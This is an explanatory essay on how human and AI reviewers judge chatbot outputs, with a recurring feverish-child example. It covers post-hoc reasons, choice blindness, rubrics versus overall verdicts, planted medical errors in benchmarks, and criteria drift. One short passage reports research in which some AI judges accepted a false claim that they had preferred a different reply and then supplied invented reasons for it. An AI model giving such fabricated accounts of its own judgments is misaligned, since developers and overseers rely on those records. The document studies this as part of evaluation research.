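Locking the first verdict stops reviewers from changing it as they explain it, but expecting to give reasons can still affect the verdict. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, some students solved the problems in silence and reported their thoughts only after answering. Their accuracy still changed significantly on some tasks, usually in the same direction as when students thought aloud. They may have worked harder or tried to memorise details because they knew they would have to report their thoughts. The evidence is limited, since two of these conditions had only three students per task,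 but reviewers who know they will be asked for reasons on the next screen could easily behave in the same way.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators gave their verdicts on AI outputs before explaining them. They made 4,200 comparisons in total between chatbot replies, choosing one reply or "neutral", then watched replays of their own sessions and talked about their reasoning. A language model usually predicted an annotator's other verdicts better when it had these explanations as well as examples of that person's verdicts than when it had the examples alone. Explanations given after the verdict can evidently contain useful information about a reviewer's standards.

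He and colleagues argue, citing Ericsson and Simon, that the explanations could not interfere with the judgments because annotators gave them after judging. They did not test this with a group of annotators who judged the replies without having to explain their judgments. No published experiment appears to have tested whether recording the verdict first protects reviewers' judgments of AI outputs from the effects of explaining them.

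A developer could test whether explaining a judgment changes it by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups and giving them all the same outputs, some with planted errors. The first group would give only verdicts and would not expect to explain them. The second would give the verdict before the reason, and the third would give the reason before the verdict. If the second group's initial verdicts differed from the first group's, the likely cause would be the expectation of having to give reasons. The developer could try to reduce this effect by asking for reasons on a random tenth of the outputs, and only after locking the verdict.

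The developer would need about 1,100 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Verdicts by the same reviewer are not fully independent, so the developer would need more if a few clinicians did all the work.

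## Whether the stated reason is the real one

If the software locks the clinician's verdict before asking for a reason, the explanation can't change the verdict, but it can still be wrong about what caused it. Suppose the soothing tone of the fever reply made the clinician uneasy. The clinician marks the reply "unsafe", looks for a medical fault to explain the verdict, finds that the chatbot never asked how much the child was drinking, and writes that down. The fault is real and the verdict may be right. But an engineer who adds the question and keeps the tone won't understand why the clinician marks the new version unsafe too.

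### Reasons that people infer

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such errors are common. They proposed that when people explain a judgment, they usually can't directly observe what caused it. Instead, people infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and are right when that cause is also the actual one.

In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some students read the full extract. Others read a version that left out the description of the baby's messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. Removing a description changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said that the description had increased the impact.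 Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the others seem to have gained no special insight from reading it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows found that how accurately people report what influenced a judgment depends on the kind of judgment. Women read one of several versions of a job applicant's file, which might mention that the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged the applicant, then said how much each detail had influenced them. The correlation between reported and actual influences was 0.94 for judgments of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Observers who had seen only a summary of the details were about as accurate as the participants on both judgments. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent, but not about what makes them likeable.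 By the same logic, a clinician's stated reason is probably more reliable when it concerns a wrong dose than a cold tone.

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some participants may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. In a 1978 reply (abstract on PhilArchive), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. Averages can also hide people who are right about themselves, because the average might not change if a description upset some readers more and others less. This is unlikely to explain the crib result, since the few students who didn't report an increase would have had to feel a very large decrease. Another possible explanation is that a story about a drowned baby is already so upsetting that no single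 detail can add much.

Another objection concerns Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation confuses the decision process with its causes. A shopper could report accurately that she had compared the knit of each pair and liked the last one best, without knowing that the order had affected her preference. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the order of two chatbot replies affects which one reviewers choose.

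Newer evidence is more favourable to people's self-knowledge. In five studies, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between options with several attributes, as they might when renting a home, and to report how they had decided. The researchers used statistical models to infer the decision process from the choices. Participants' reports matched this inferred process better than informed observers' guesses did, which suggests that participants weren't merely inferring their reasons as an observer would. Reviewers may therefore report their reasons fairly well when an output's qualities are laid out separately, though this is less certain when they react to a whole reply.

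### Defending a choice one did not make

A card trick can show that a particular person's stated reason is false, which comparing groups can't do. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

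Some of the explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others, so an auditor could not have picked out the false ones by reading them.

People notice more changes when the subject matters to them, but still miss about half. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a survey with a hidden paper slip that later reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once and 47% in all, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. Politically active people caught more reversals in statements about current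 issues than in statements about abstract principles, so professionals may also do better in their own field, though none of these experiments tested that.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on people comparing AI replies. Fifty online annotators chose the better of two replies. Four times each, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. One annotator had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The reply shown in its place said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

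The page showed just one reply, without the label A or B, so annotators had no easy way to check. Some may also have noticed and kept quiet. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of the justifications fitted the reply they had originally chosen. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people pointed out more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which suggests that trust partly explains the silence. Pupils widen with surprise, but measurements of them conflict. Johansson's team found no sign of surprise at undetected swaps, whereas the more recent *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence that people detect some of them covertly. But politeness can't be the whole explanation, because Vogel found in a thesis that people still missed false feedback after being told to look for it.

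These experiments show that people can give a convincing reason for a verdict they never reached, but not how often reviewers do so when nobody has tampered with the verdict. A software fault could cause the same problem by accident. If it reverses the order of two replies after the verdict but before the request for a reason, many reviewers will justify the wrong one. Developers can make such a fault easier to notice by showing both replies again with the recorded choice clearly marked.

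AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the verdict, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A developer who stores only an AI judge's verdict and asks for the reason later may therefore get an invented one.

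### False reasons and later verdicts

A false reason can also influence what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. Without a swap, they chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap they had not noticed, they returned to their original choice only 44% of the time. In these cases, participants both believed they had chosen the other face and explained why, so the experiment can't separate the effects of believing and explaining.

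Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did separate them in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They secretly moved some of the answers given by 140 people to the opposite side of a 100-point scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to give reasons for it. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A few minutes later, their attitudes on those issues had moved towards the false answer by about 20 points if they had only confirmed it and about 29 points if they had explained it. A week later the shift was smaller, but 41% of these attitudes were still on the opposite side of the scale, compared with 12% for unaltered answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same pattern.

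A clinician who wrongly attributes a verdict to the missing question may similarly start looking for missing questions. The clinician's reasons would then match their later verdicts better, but only because the first reason had changed their standard. This is speculative, because Strandberg and colleagues altered the answers, whereas the clinician's verdict is real and only the reason is wrong.

### Reasons drafted by an AI

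Some developers may want to save reviewers time by having a model draft a rationale that they approve or edit. The record then looks complete even if the reviewer never had that reason in mind, and the draft may also change the verdict. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such text affects people's judgments in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They used 100 common-sense questions (such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private), each with one correct and one incorrect answer. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading GPT-4o's arguments for it, against it or both.

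The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, but they still moved the ratings. These are the average changes from ratings without any argument, for the two sets of questions:

| GPT-4o's argument | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

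Arguing for a correct answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely "plausible" makes people doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may also have contributed. Comparing ratings after arguments for and against an answer avoids that problem, and those ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points. For a reviewer, the most worrying result is the large drop for correct answers, because a fluent argument could talk them out of a sound verdict. Showing both sides didn't restore the original ratings of correct answers.

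Reviewers can also lose track of their own standard when they start from a model's labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote instructions for a model that rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They revised their instructions repeatedly after reading the model's labels and, in some conditions, its explanations. At the end they labelled tweets themselves, and only nine had brought the model closer to their own labels. Even that number may be too high, because if the model's output had influenced the participants, their final labels would have agreed with it more. *Prompting in the Dark* recommends starting with at least a small set of labels made by hand, and warns designers about overreliance on the model's predictions. For the same reason, a clinician should record a verdict and a rough reason before seeing an AI's draft, and the developer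 should keep both versions.

### Testing a stated reason

A checker can test whether a cited feature matters by changing it and asking for a fresh verdict, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the crib. Suppose a clinician wrote that the fever reply was unsafe because it never asked how much the child was drinking. The developer takes a batch of similar replies and makes four versions of each. Clinicians then judge one version of each reply, without knowing what the developer changed. In this invented example, they mark the following shares unsafe:

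| | Advises waiting three days | Advises calling a doctor today |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask about drinking | 80% | 25% |
| Asks about drinking | 75% | 20% |

Adding the question makes little difference but changing the advice to wait makes a large one, so the three-day wait is more likely to have caused most of these verdicts, though individual clinicians may differ. If the share of clinicians who judged the reply unsafe had stayed at 80% until the developer fixed both faults, either fault alone would have been enough to make the reply unsafe. Testing only the missing question would then have wrongly suggested that it was irrelevant. Returning an edited reply to the same clinician requires fewer clinicians, but they may remember the original, and a changed verdict may only reflect ordinary inconsistency.

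The developer can also give the reason alone to a second reviewer and ask what verdict it supports. "Never asked how much she is drinking" clearly supports "unsafe", while "the tone is very reassuring" could support either. In a variation on Wu's method of tracing justifications to replies, the second reviewer sees the reason beside several replies and tries to pick the reply it describes. A reason that fits all of them, such as "bad advice", is of little use to an auditor. These checks show whether a reason is specific and supports the verdict, but an invented reason can pass both.

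The developer can compare the reason with the clinician's other verdicts without asking for new reviews. Suppose the clinician has judged 60 replies about sick children. The clinician marked 12 of the 30 replies that didn't ask whether the child was drinking as unsafe, and 11 of the 30 that did, so the missing question seems to have had little effect on the verdicts. But the clinician marked 18 of the 25 replies with a soothing tone as unsafe, and only 5 of the other 35. This suggests that tone matters more than the clinician realises. But soothing replies may also be more likely to advise waiting, so to isolate the effect of tone, the developer would need to vary it separately or fit a statistical model to many more verdicts.

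A reason that fails these tests can still be useful, because other people can check whether it is true of the reply. The chatbot didn't ask how much the child was drinking, and a paediatrician can say whether that omission is dangerous, whatever first made the clinician uneasy. Fixing it may improve the chatbot even if the clinician's next verdict stays the same. A stated reason that isn't the real one does more damage if the developer uses it to predict what the clinician will flag or to train an AI judge to apply the same standard.

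Challenging a reason can also bring out a better one. Suppose a colleague points out that the parent said earlier in the conversation how much the child was drinking. The clinician may then withdraw the verdict. If the clinician accepts the correction but still considers the reply unsafe, the developer knows to ask what else is wrong with it.

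## Replacing an overall verdict with written criteria

A developer who can't rely on the reasons reviewers give afterwards can decide in advance which reasons should count. The developer gives clinicians a rubric, a written list of criteria, and asks whether the fever reply meets each one, rather than whether it is safe overall. The record then holds several small verdicts, and a colleague can check each one against the text. But whoever writes the list has to guess what will matter before seeing the reply, and a clinician who notices something else has nowhere to record it.

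### How a rubric produces a score

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide a judgment. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several qualities separately, and with an atomic rubric, the grader answers only yes-or-no questions. They class HealthBench, the test of health answers whose physician grades Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, as atomic.

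HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Each conversation has its own rubric, and Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, explain how the scoring works. The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. Negative points mark a fault, so a reply that "meets" such a criterion loses points. An AI judge checks the reply against one criterion at a time, and the score is

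score = (points of all criteria the reply meets) / (all positive points available)

A clinician might write the following rubric for the fever conversation (the criteria and points are invented):

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct dose of a suitable medicine | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks how much the child is drinking | +8 | No | 0 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +6 | No | 0 |
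| Uses calm, plain language | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Advises waiting although the child is drinking less | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The reply earns 2 of 25 points, or 8%. Someone thinking mainly about medicines might have written only three criteria: a correct dose (+7), plain language (+4) and advice on when to call a doctor (+5). The same reply would then have earned all 16 points. An auditor could confirm every mark under either rubric without learning which rubric was better.

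Adding up points also lets a reply's good qualities offset dangerous ones. A longer reply that met all four positive criteria but still told the parent to wait would score (25 − 9) / 25 = 64%. A clinician giving an overall verdict could call that reply unsafe. To keep that option, a developer can make some criteria grounds for failing the whole reply, whatever its score.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained models on weighted rubrics of this kind. Their annotators had to write criteria that each test one thing, do not overlap, can be judged objectively and need no outside explanation. Together the criteria also had to cover everything that matters, which is the hardest rule to follow. In one example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky.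 Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

Rezaei and colleagues also describe the cost of missing criteria mathematically. Suppose the true value of an answer is the sum of the points for every criterion that matters, written or not. Then

true value − rubric value = Σ wᵢfᵢ, summed over the unwritten criteria

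where wᵢ is the number of points criterion i deserves and fᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric can therefore be wrong by at most the total size of the missing weights. Rezaei and colleagues prove a similar limit on how far a missing criterion can push each step of training in the wrong direction. Nobody can calculate the limit in practice, because that would require knowing what is missing, but it shows why ten more criteria about trivial matters help less than one about dehydration.

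Criteria can come from people who wouldn't write a rubric on their own. Goldfarb and colleagues derived theirs from interviews with experts. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states. Participants discussed how AI-generated images should show objects they knew well, such as a guide cane or a snake boat, and the researchers turned the discussions into criteria. They kept the debate about what makes an image appropriate separate from the technical work of scoring it, so that participants could contribute without knowing about AI judges.

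### Criteria that appear during grading

People need criteria to grade outputs, but even experts may not know all their criteria until they have graded something, because grading helps them work out what their criteria are. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift.

Shankar and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria and drafts several checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumbs up or down, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks. Nine practitioners used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Most used it on a model that picked out well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets and described each in a sentence.

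As they graded, participants added criteria and changed what existing ones meant. Several went back to correct earlier grades. Two chose to grade some outputs before setting any criteria, and one of them said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. Three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single thumbs up or down, and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

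The study was small, recruited volunteers through a Twitter post, and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often drift happens or how long it lasts. A clinician who has reviewed thousands of replies may also have a more settled standard than someone new to the task. But participants' criteria changed within one session even though the task was simple, so reviewers' criteria probably drift at least as much when they judge open-ended medical advice.

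Drift in a reviewer's standard makes the record inconsistent even when every change is an improvement. Suppose a clinician grading 200 replies realises at number 120 that a chatbot should always ask about drinking. The first 119 verdicts follow one standard and the rest another, although the file shows one clinician and one rubric. The developer can prevent this confusion by saving the rubric version with each verdict, noting which output prompted each change, and having the clinician regrade a sample of the earlier replies. If many of those verdicts change, the whole early batch needs regrading.

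Involving people in choosing criteria seems to help. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on 100 product descriptions written by a model, 49 of them bad. EvalGen, which used criteria that people had chosen, caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while the automatic tool caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of 84 medical conversations, however, the two tools did equally well and caught only a third of the bad outputs, so sensible criteria were not enough to produce checks that worked.

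Rezaei and colleagues use a related idea in training. As a model learns, a second model compares its answers with those of an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric ignores and turns them into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people. They found that a model could identify new criteria more easily from two answers than from one. Clinicians might also find it easier to say what is missing from the fever reply when they see it beside a reply that asks about drinking.

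### Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared written criteria with overall judgment for decades. In a typical examination, a trainee interviews an actor or performs a procedure on a model while an examiner watches. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* explains that examiners may use a checklist, to record whether the trainee performed each action, or a global rating scale. On a global scale, the examiner may give one overall impression or rate several broad qualities, so it often records more than a holistic rating of an AI output does.

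The early results favoured global ratings. Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across test stations than their checklist scores, and better at separating trainees by level of training. The global ratings were no more reliable or valid when examiners also filled in a checklist.

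In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999), 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each carried out two 15-minute interviews with actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that checklists reward thoroughness. A student asks every question on the list, while an experienced doctor soon suspects what is wrong and asks only what would confirm it or rule it out.

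But the experienced doctors' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the students'. The study therefore shows that the checklist didn't give higher scores to more experienced doctors, but not that it failed to give higher scores for better medicine. Examiners could also see and hear the candidates, so they may have given higher global ratings to people who seemed senior.

Later research is kinder to checklists. Ilgen and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, reviewed 45 studies that had used both. They combined the results where enough studies reported the same measure:

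| Measure | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners (reliability) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across test stations (reliability) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings, and the two scores had an average correlation of 0.76. A trainee's global ratings were more consistent across tasks. Global ratings were also more practical, because one scale can serve many tasks, whereas each task needs its own checklist.

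Individual studies vary widely around these averages. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 people on an emergency care course, the checklist was the least reliable format and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global ratings. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, a 22-item checklist for washing and dressing before surgery reached an agreement of 0.99 and was particularly good at telling novices from everyone else. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found that both formats could separate 45 physicians by skill at scanning a healthy heart, and that the checklist was more reliable. Its checklist used a five-point scale for each item, which may have left more room for the examiner's judgment than a tick would.

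Scrubbing for surgery has correct steps in a known order, and missing one is a mistake no matter who does it. Some AI review is similar, such as checking that a summary contains six required fields. The fever reply is closer to the doctors' interviews, because which question matters depends on what the parent has already said. A rubric that gives a point for each of 15 sensible questions would reward a chatbot for asking a worried parent all of them. The medical evidence doesn't support global ratings by untrained reviewers, though, because the examiners whose global ratings did well were experts.

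### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues tested directly whether rubrics register dangerous mistakes. They planted errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks:

1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of medical error could plausibly occur in that answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. An error type went forward only if both agreed.
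3. A further model inserted one error of that type and left the rest of the answer as it was. It did not see the rubric.
4. A program checked the size of the edit, and an AI judge checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care.
5. The benchmark's usual AI judge scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
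|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, most errors left the score unchanged. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose scored the same as the answer with the safe dose. The number of criteria may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks, since HealthBench averaged 11.45 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional only 2.16. An unchanged score was still the most common result on HealthBench when two other AI models were used as judges.

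The results depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 73% of cases where the altered answer told a patient to wait when they needed care, but in only 20% of cases with a wrong dose. Physicians who write a rubric can foresee that a chatbot might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong dose it might give. A criterion such as "recommends paracetamol for the fever" is met even if the reply gives a hundred times the right dose.

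Not every planted error was important, so some ties may have been reasonable. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assess 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%), barely more than the roughly 68% expected by chance if each said yes 80.3% of the time. Farrow and colleagues warn that corrections for chance are unstable when one answer is this common.

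Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including false confidence and invented evidence. In one pair, the altered answer attributed a correct statistic about hair transplants to a study that did not exist. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to the operation. On the other nine types, which mostly involved wrong or missing instructions, reviewers agreed 84% of the time. They were unanimous about wrong doses, which usually left the score unchanged, so disagreement among clinicians can't explain the worst failures.

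More specific criteria help. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues compared a general rubric, with criteria such as "medically accurate", with detailed rubrics that named the facts to look for. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4.1 ranked the true answer higher 64% of the time with the general rubric and 79% with the detailed ones, counting ties as half. When the researchers removed the criteria that named checkable facts, the second figure fell to 66%. The test was unusually favourable to the detailed rubrics, because the model that wrote them had seen the source of the correct answers.

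Farrow and colleagues also tried an automatic fact-checker on 380 pairs that had received equal rubric scores. It searched for evidence on each claim and flagged the planted error in about 78% of the altered answers. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the originals, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. A clinician would have to look at more than half of all answers to follow up every flag.

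The errors were artificial, and AI judges did the scoring. A clinician using the same rubric would probably notice a hundredfold overdose, and might mark the reply down on some other criterion or complain to a colleague, but the rubric would still have no proper place to record the error. An open field for "anything else that makes this reply unsafe" would take almost no effort to include and would give the clinician a place to record it.

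### Weaknesses that experts find in research papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from rubrics on a different task. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and specified what each had to achieve to succeed. An AI agent drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Nine AI agents then attempted every follow-up, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions.

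To check the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave the author of each original paper three of the AI-written follow-ups, without saying which agent had written them. The experts said whether each paper had achieved its goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and how its quality and impact compared with their own paper. Lee and colleagues split the replies into separate criticisms. They counted how many criticisms at least one rubric item addressed, and how often the AI judge's verdict on those items agreed with the expert:

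| Expert's question | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | AI judge agreed, where addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| How good is the science? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These percentages are averages across papers. Counting every criticism equally gives lower figures, because the rubrics missed more on papers that experts criticized more. The rubrics addressed 125 of the 133 major weaknesses, and the judge agreed on 104 of those, or 78% of all 133. For scientific quality, it reproduced 35 of 73 criticisms, or 48%.

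Some of the remaining criticisms seem hard to turn into rubric items, such as one expert's complaint that the papers "do not tell a story". Another expert wrote that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this subject, and the AI judge gave the paper high marks on both because the paper compared its method with several others. The expert did not dispute that the comparisons were there, so an item can describe the right quality and still fail if the judge looks only for outward signs of it.

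The two studies tested rubrics on different kinds of fault. Lee and colleagues looked at papers with large, varied faults, and the experts judged them by conditions they had helped to set. Farrow and colleagues changed one detail in an answer and left the rest alone. Rubrics may well capture most of what is wrong with poor work and still miss the single serious mistake in good work. As models improve, more of a reviewer's job will be finding that kind of mistake. Lee and colleagues also started from the experts' criticisms, so their percentages don't show how often work lost marks under the rubric for something that no expert minded.

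### Asking about features or about the rule

A rubric can change the verdict even if it leaves nothing out. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) had people label online comments and pictures of clothes, meals and dogs. One group answered factual questions about the dogs, such as whether they looked aggressive, without knowing why anyone was asking. Another group read a housing policy that banned aggressive dogs and said whether each dog broke it. If the policy depends only on whether the dog is aggressive, the first group's answers should have implied as many violations as the second group found.

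Factual answers led to more recorded violations than direct judgments did in all four sets of material. The average difference in labels ranged from 8% for clothes to 20% for dogs. People seem to apply a stricter test before saying that someone has broken a rule than before saying that a feature is present, perhaps because they think about the consequences. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the factual labels also judged violations differently from models trained on direct judgments.

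A developer who asks clinicians only whether a reply "advises waiting", and then counts every yes as a safety violation, may apply a stricter standard than the clinicians would. Sometimes the developer wants that. But if the label is supposed to represent the clinicians' judgment of safety, the developer has to ask them whether the reply is safe.

### Scoring the criteria before the overall verdict

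The mediating assessments protocol keeps both kinds of judgment. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed it for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Applied to chatbot replies, it would work like this:

1. Before reading any of the replies, the clinicians agree on a few separate assessments, such as the accuracy of medical facts, the information the chatbot failed to ask for, the urgency of its advice and how a parent would understand it.
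2. The reviewer scores each assessment on its own evidence, without letting a good score on one raise another.
3. Only when all the scores are complete does the reviewer give an overall verdict. The reviewer can see the scores but does not have to add them up.

The delay is meant to keep an early impression from influencing later judgments. Otherwise, a reviewer who likes the warm tone of the fever reply may judge its medical advice more generously.

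The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls telling interviewers to score recruits on six traits, one after another, using factual questions about their lives. The interviewers objected to working like machines, so he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old free-form interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well.

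This suggests that overall judgment can be useful once a person has looked carefully at the parts. It is one case, however, and interviewers could compare recruits with soldiers whose careers they knew something about. No comparable test exists for AI review. Wilson and Schooler's experiment also provides evidence against scoring the parts first, since students who rated every attribute of every college course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. A short list of assessments may do less harm than a long one, but that is a guess.

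The protocol also conflicts with locking a first verdict before asking for reasons, because a clinician who has already marked a reply "unsafe" can't then score its parts with an open mind. A developer can avoid the conflict by randomly assigning some clinicians to give only an overall verdict and others to score the assessments first. The developer can then use planted errors to compare the two groups.

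The most useful replies are those whose scores conflict with the overall verdict. Suppose a reply about a fever scores well on every criterion and the clinician still calls it unsafe. The clinician may have made a mistake, or the list may lack a criterion. The developer should keep both results, because averaging them would hide the conflict, and then look for what the scores left out.

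## Inferring a reviewer's criteria from past verdicts

Past verdicts can also help a developer find criteria that a rubric lacks. In one method, which psychologists call policy capturing, an analyst describes each case by a set of features, then finds the feature weights that best predict one person's verdicts, without that person having to explain anything.

Suppose a clinician has rated 200 replies about feverish children from 0 (safe) to 10 (dangerous), and an assistant has noted three features of each reply. A regression chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. In this invented example, it gives

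predicted rating = 1.5 + 3.5 × (advises waiting) + 2.5 × (soothing tone) + 0.5 × (doesn't ask about drinking)

Each feature counts as 1 if the reply has it and 0 if it doesn't, so a reply with all three gets a predicted rating of 8. The analyst then asks the clinician to divide 100 points between the features according to how much each one matters:

| Feature | Share of the fitted weights | Share the clinician states |
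|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting | 54% | 45% |
| Soothing tone | 38% | 5% |
| Doesn't ask about drinking | 8% | 50% |

An AI judge that followed the clinician's stated weights would penalize missing questions far more than the clinician does, and soothing replies far less.

The clinician may still be right, though. If soothing replies nearly always advise waiting, swapping a few replies in the sample could shift the regression weight from one feature to the other. If hardly any reply asks about drinking, that omission can't explain differences in the ratings, however much it matters to the clinician. The regression also can't detect the effect of a feature that nobody recorded.

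### What people know about their own weights

Older research mostly found that people are bad at describing how much weight they give to different cues. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, summarize several decades of this research as showing that experts have poor insight into which cues they use. But Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants suggests that insight depends on the task, and Morris, Carlson and colleagues found that people had fairly good insight when options had clearly separate attributes.

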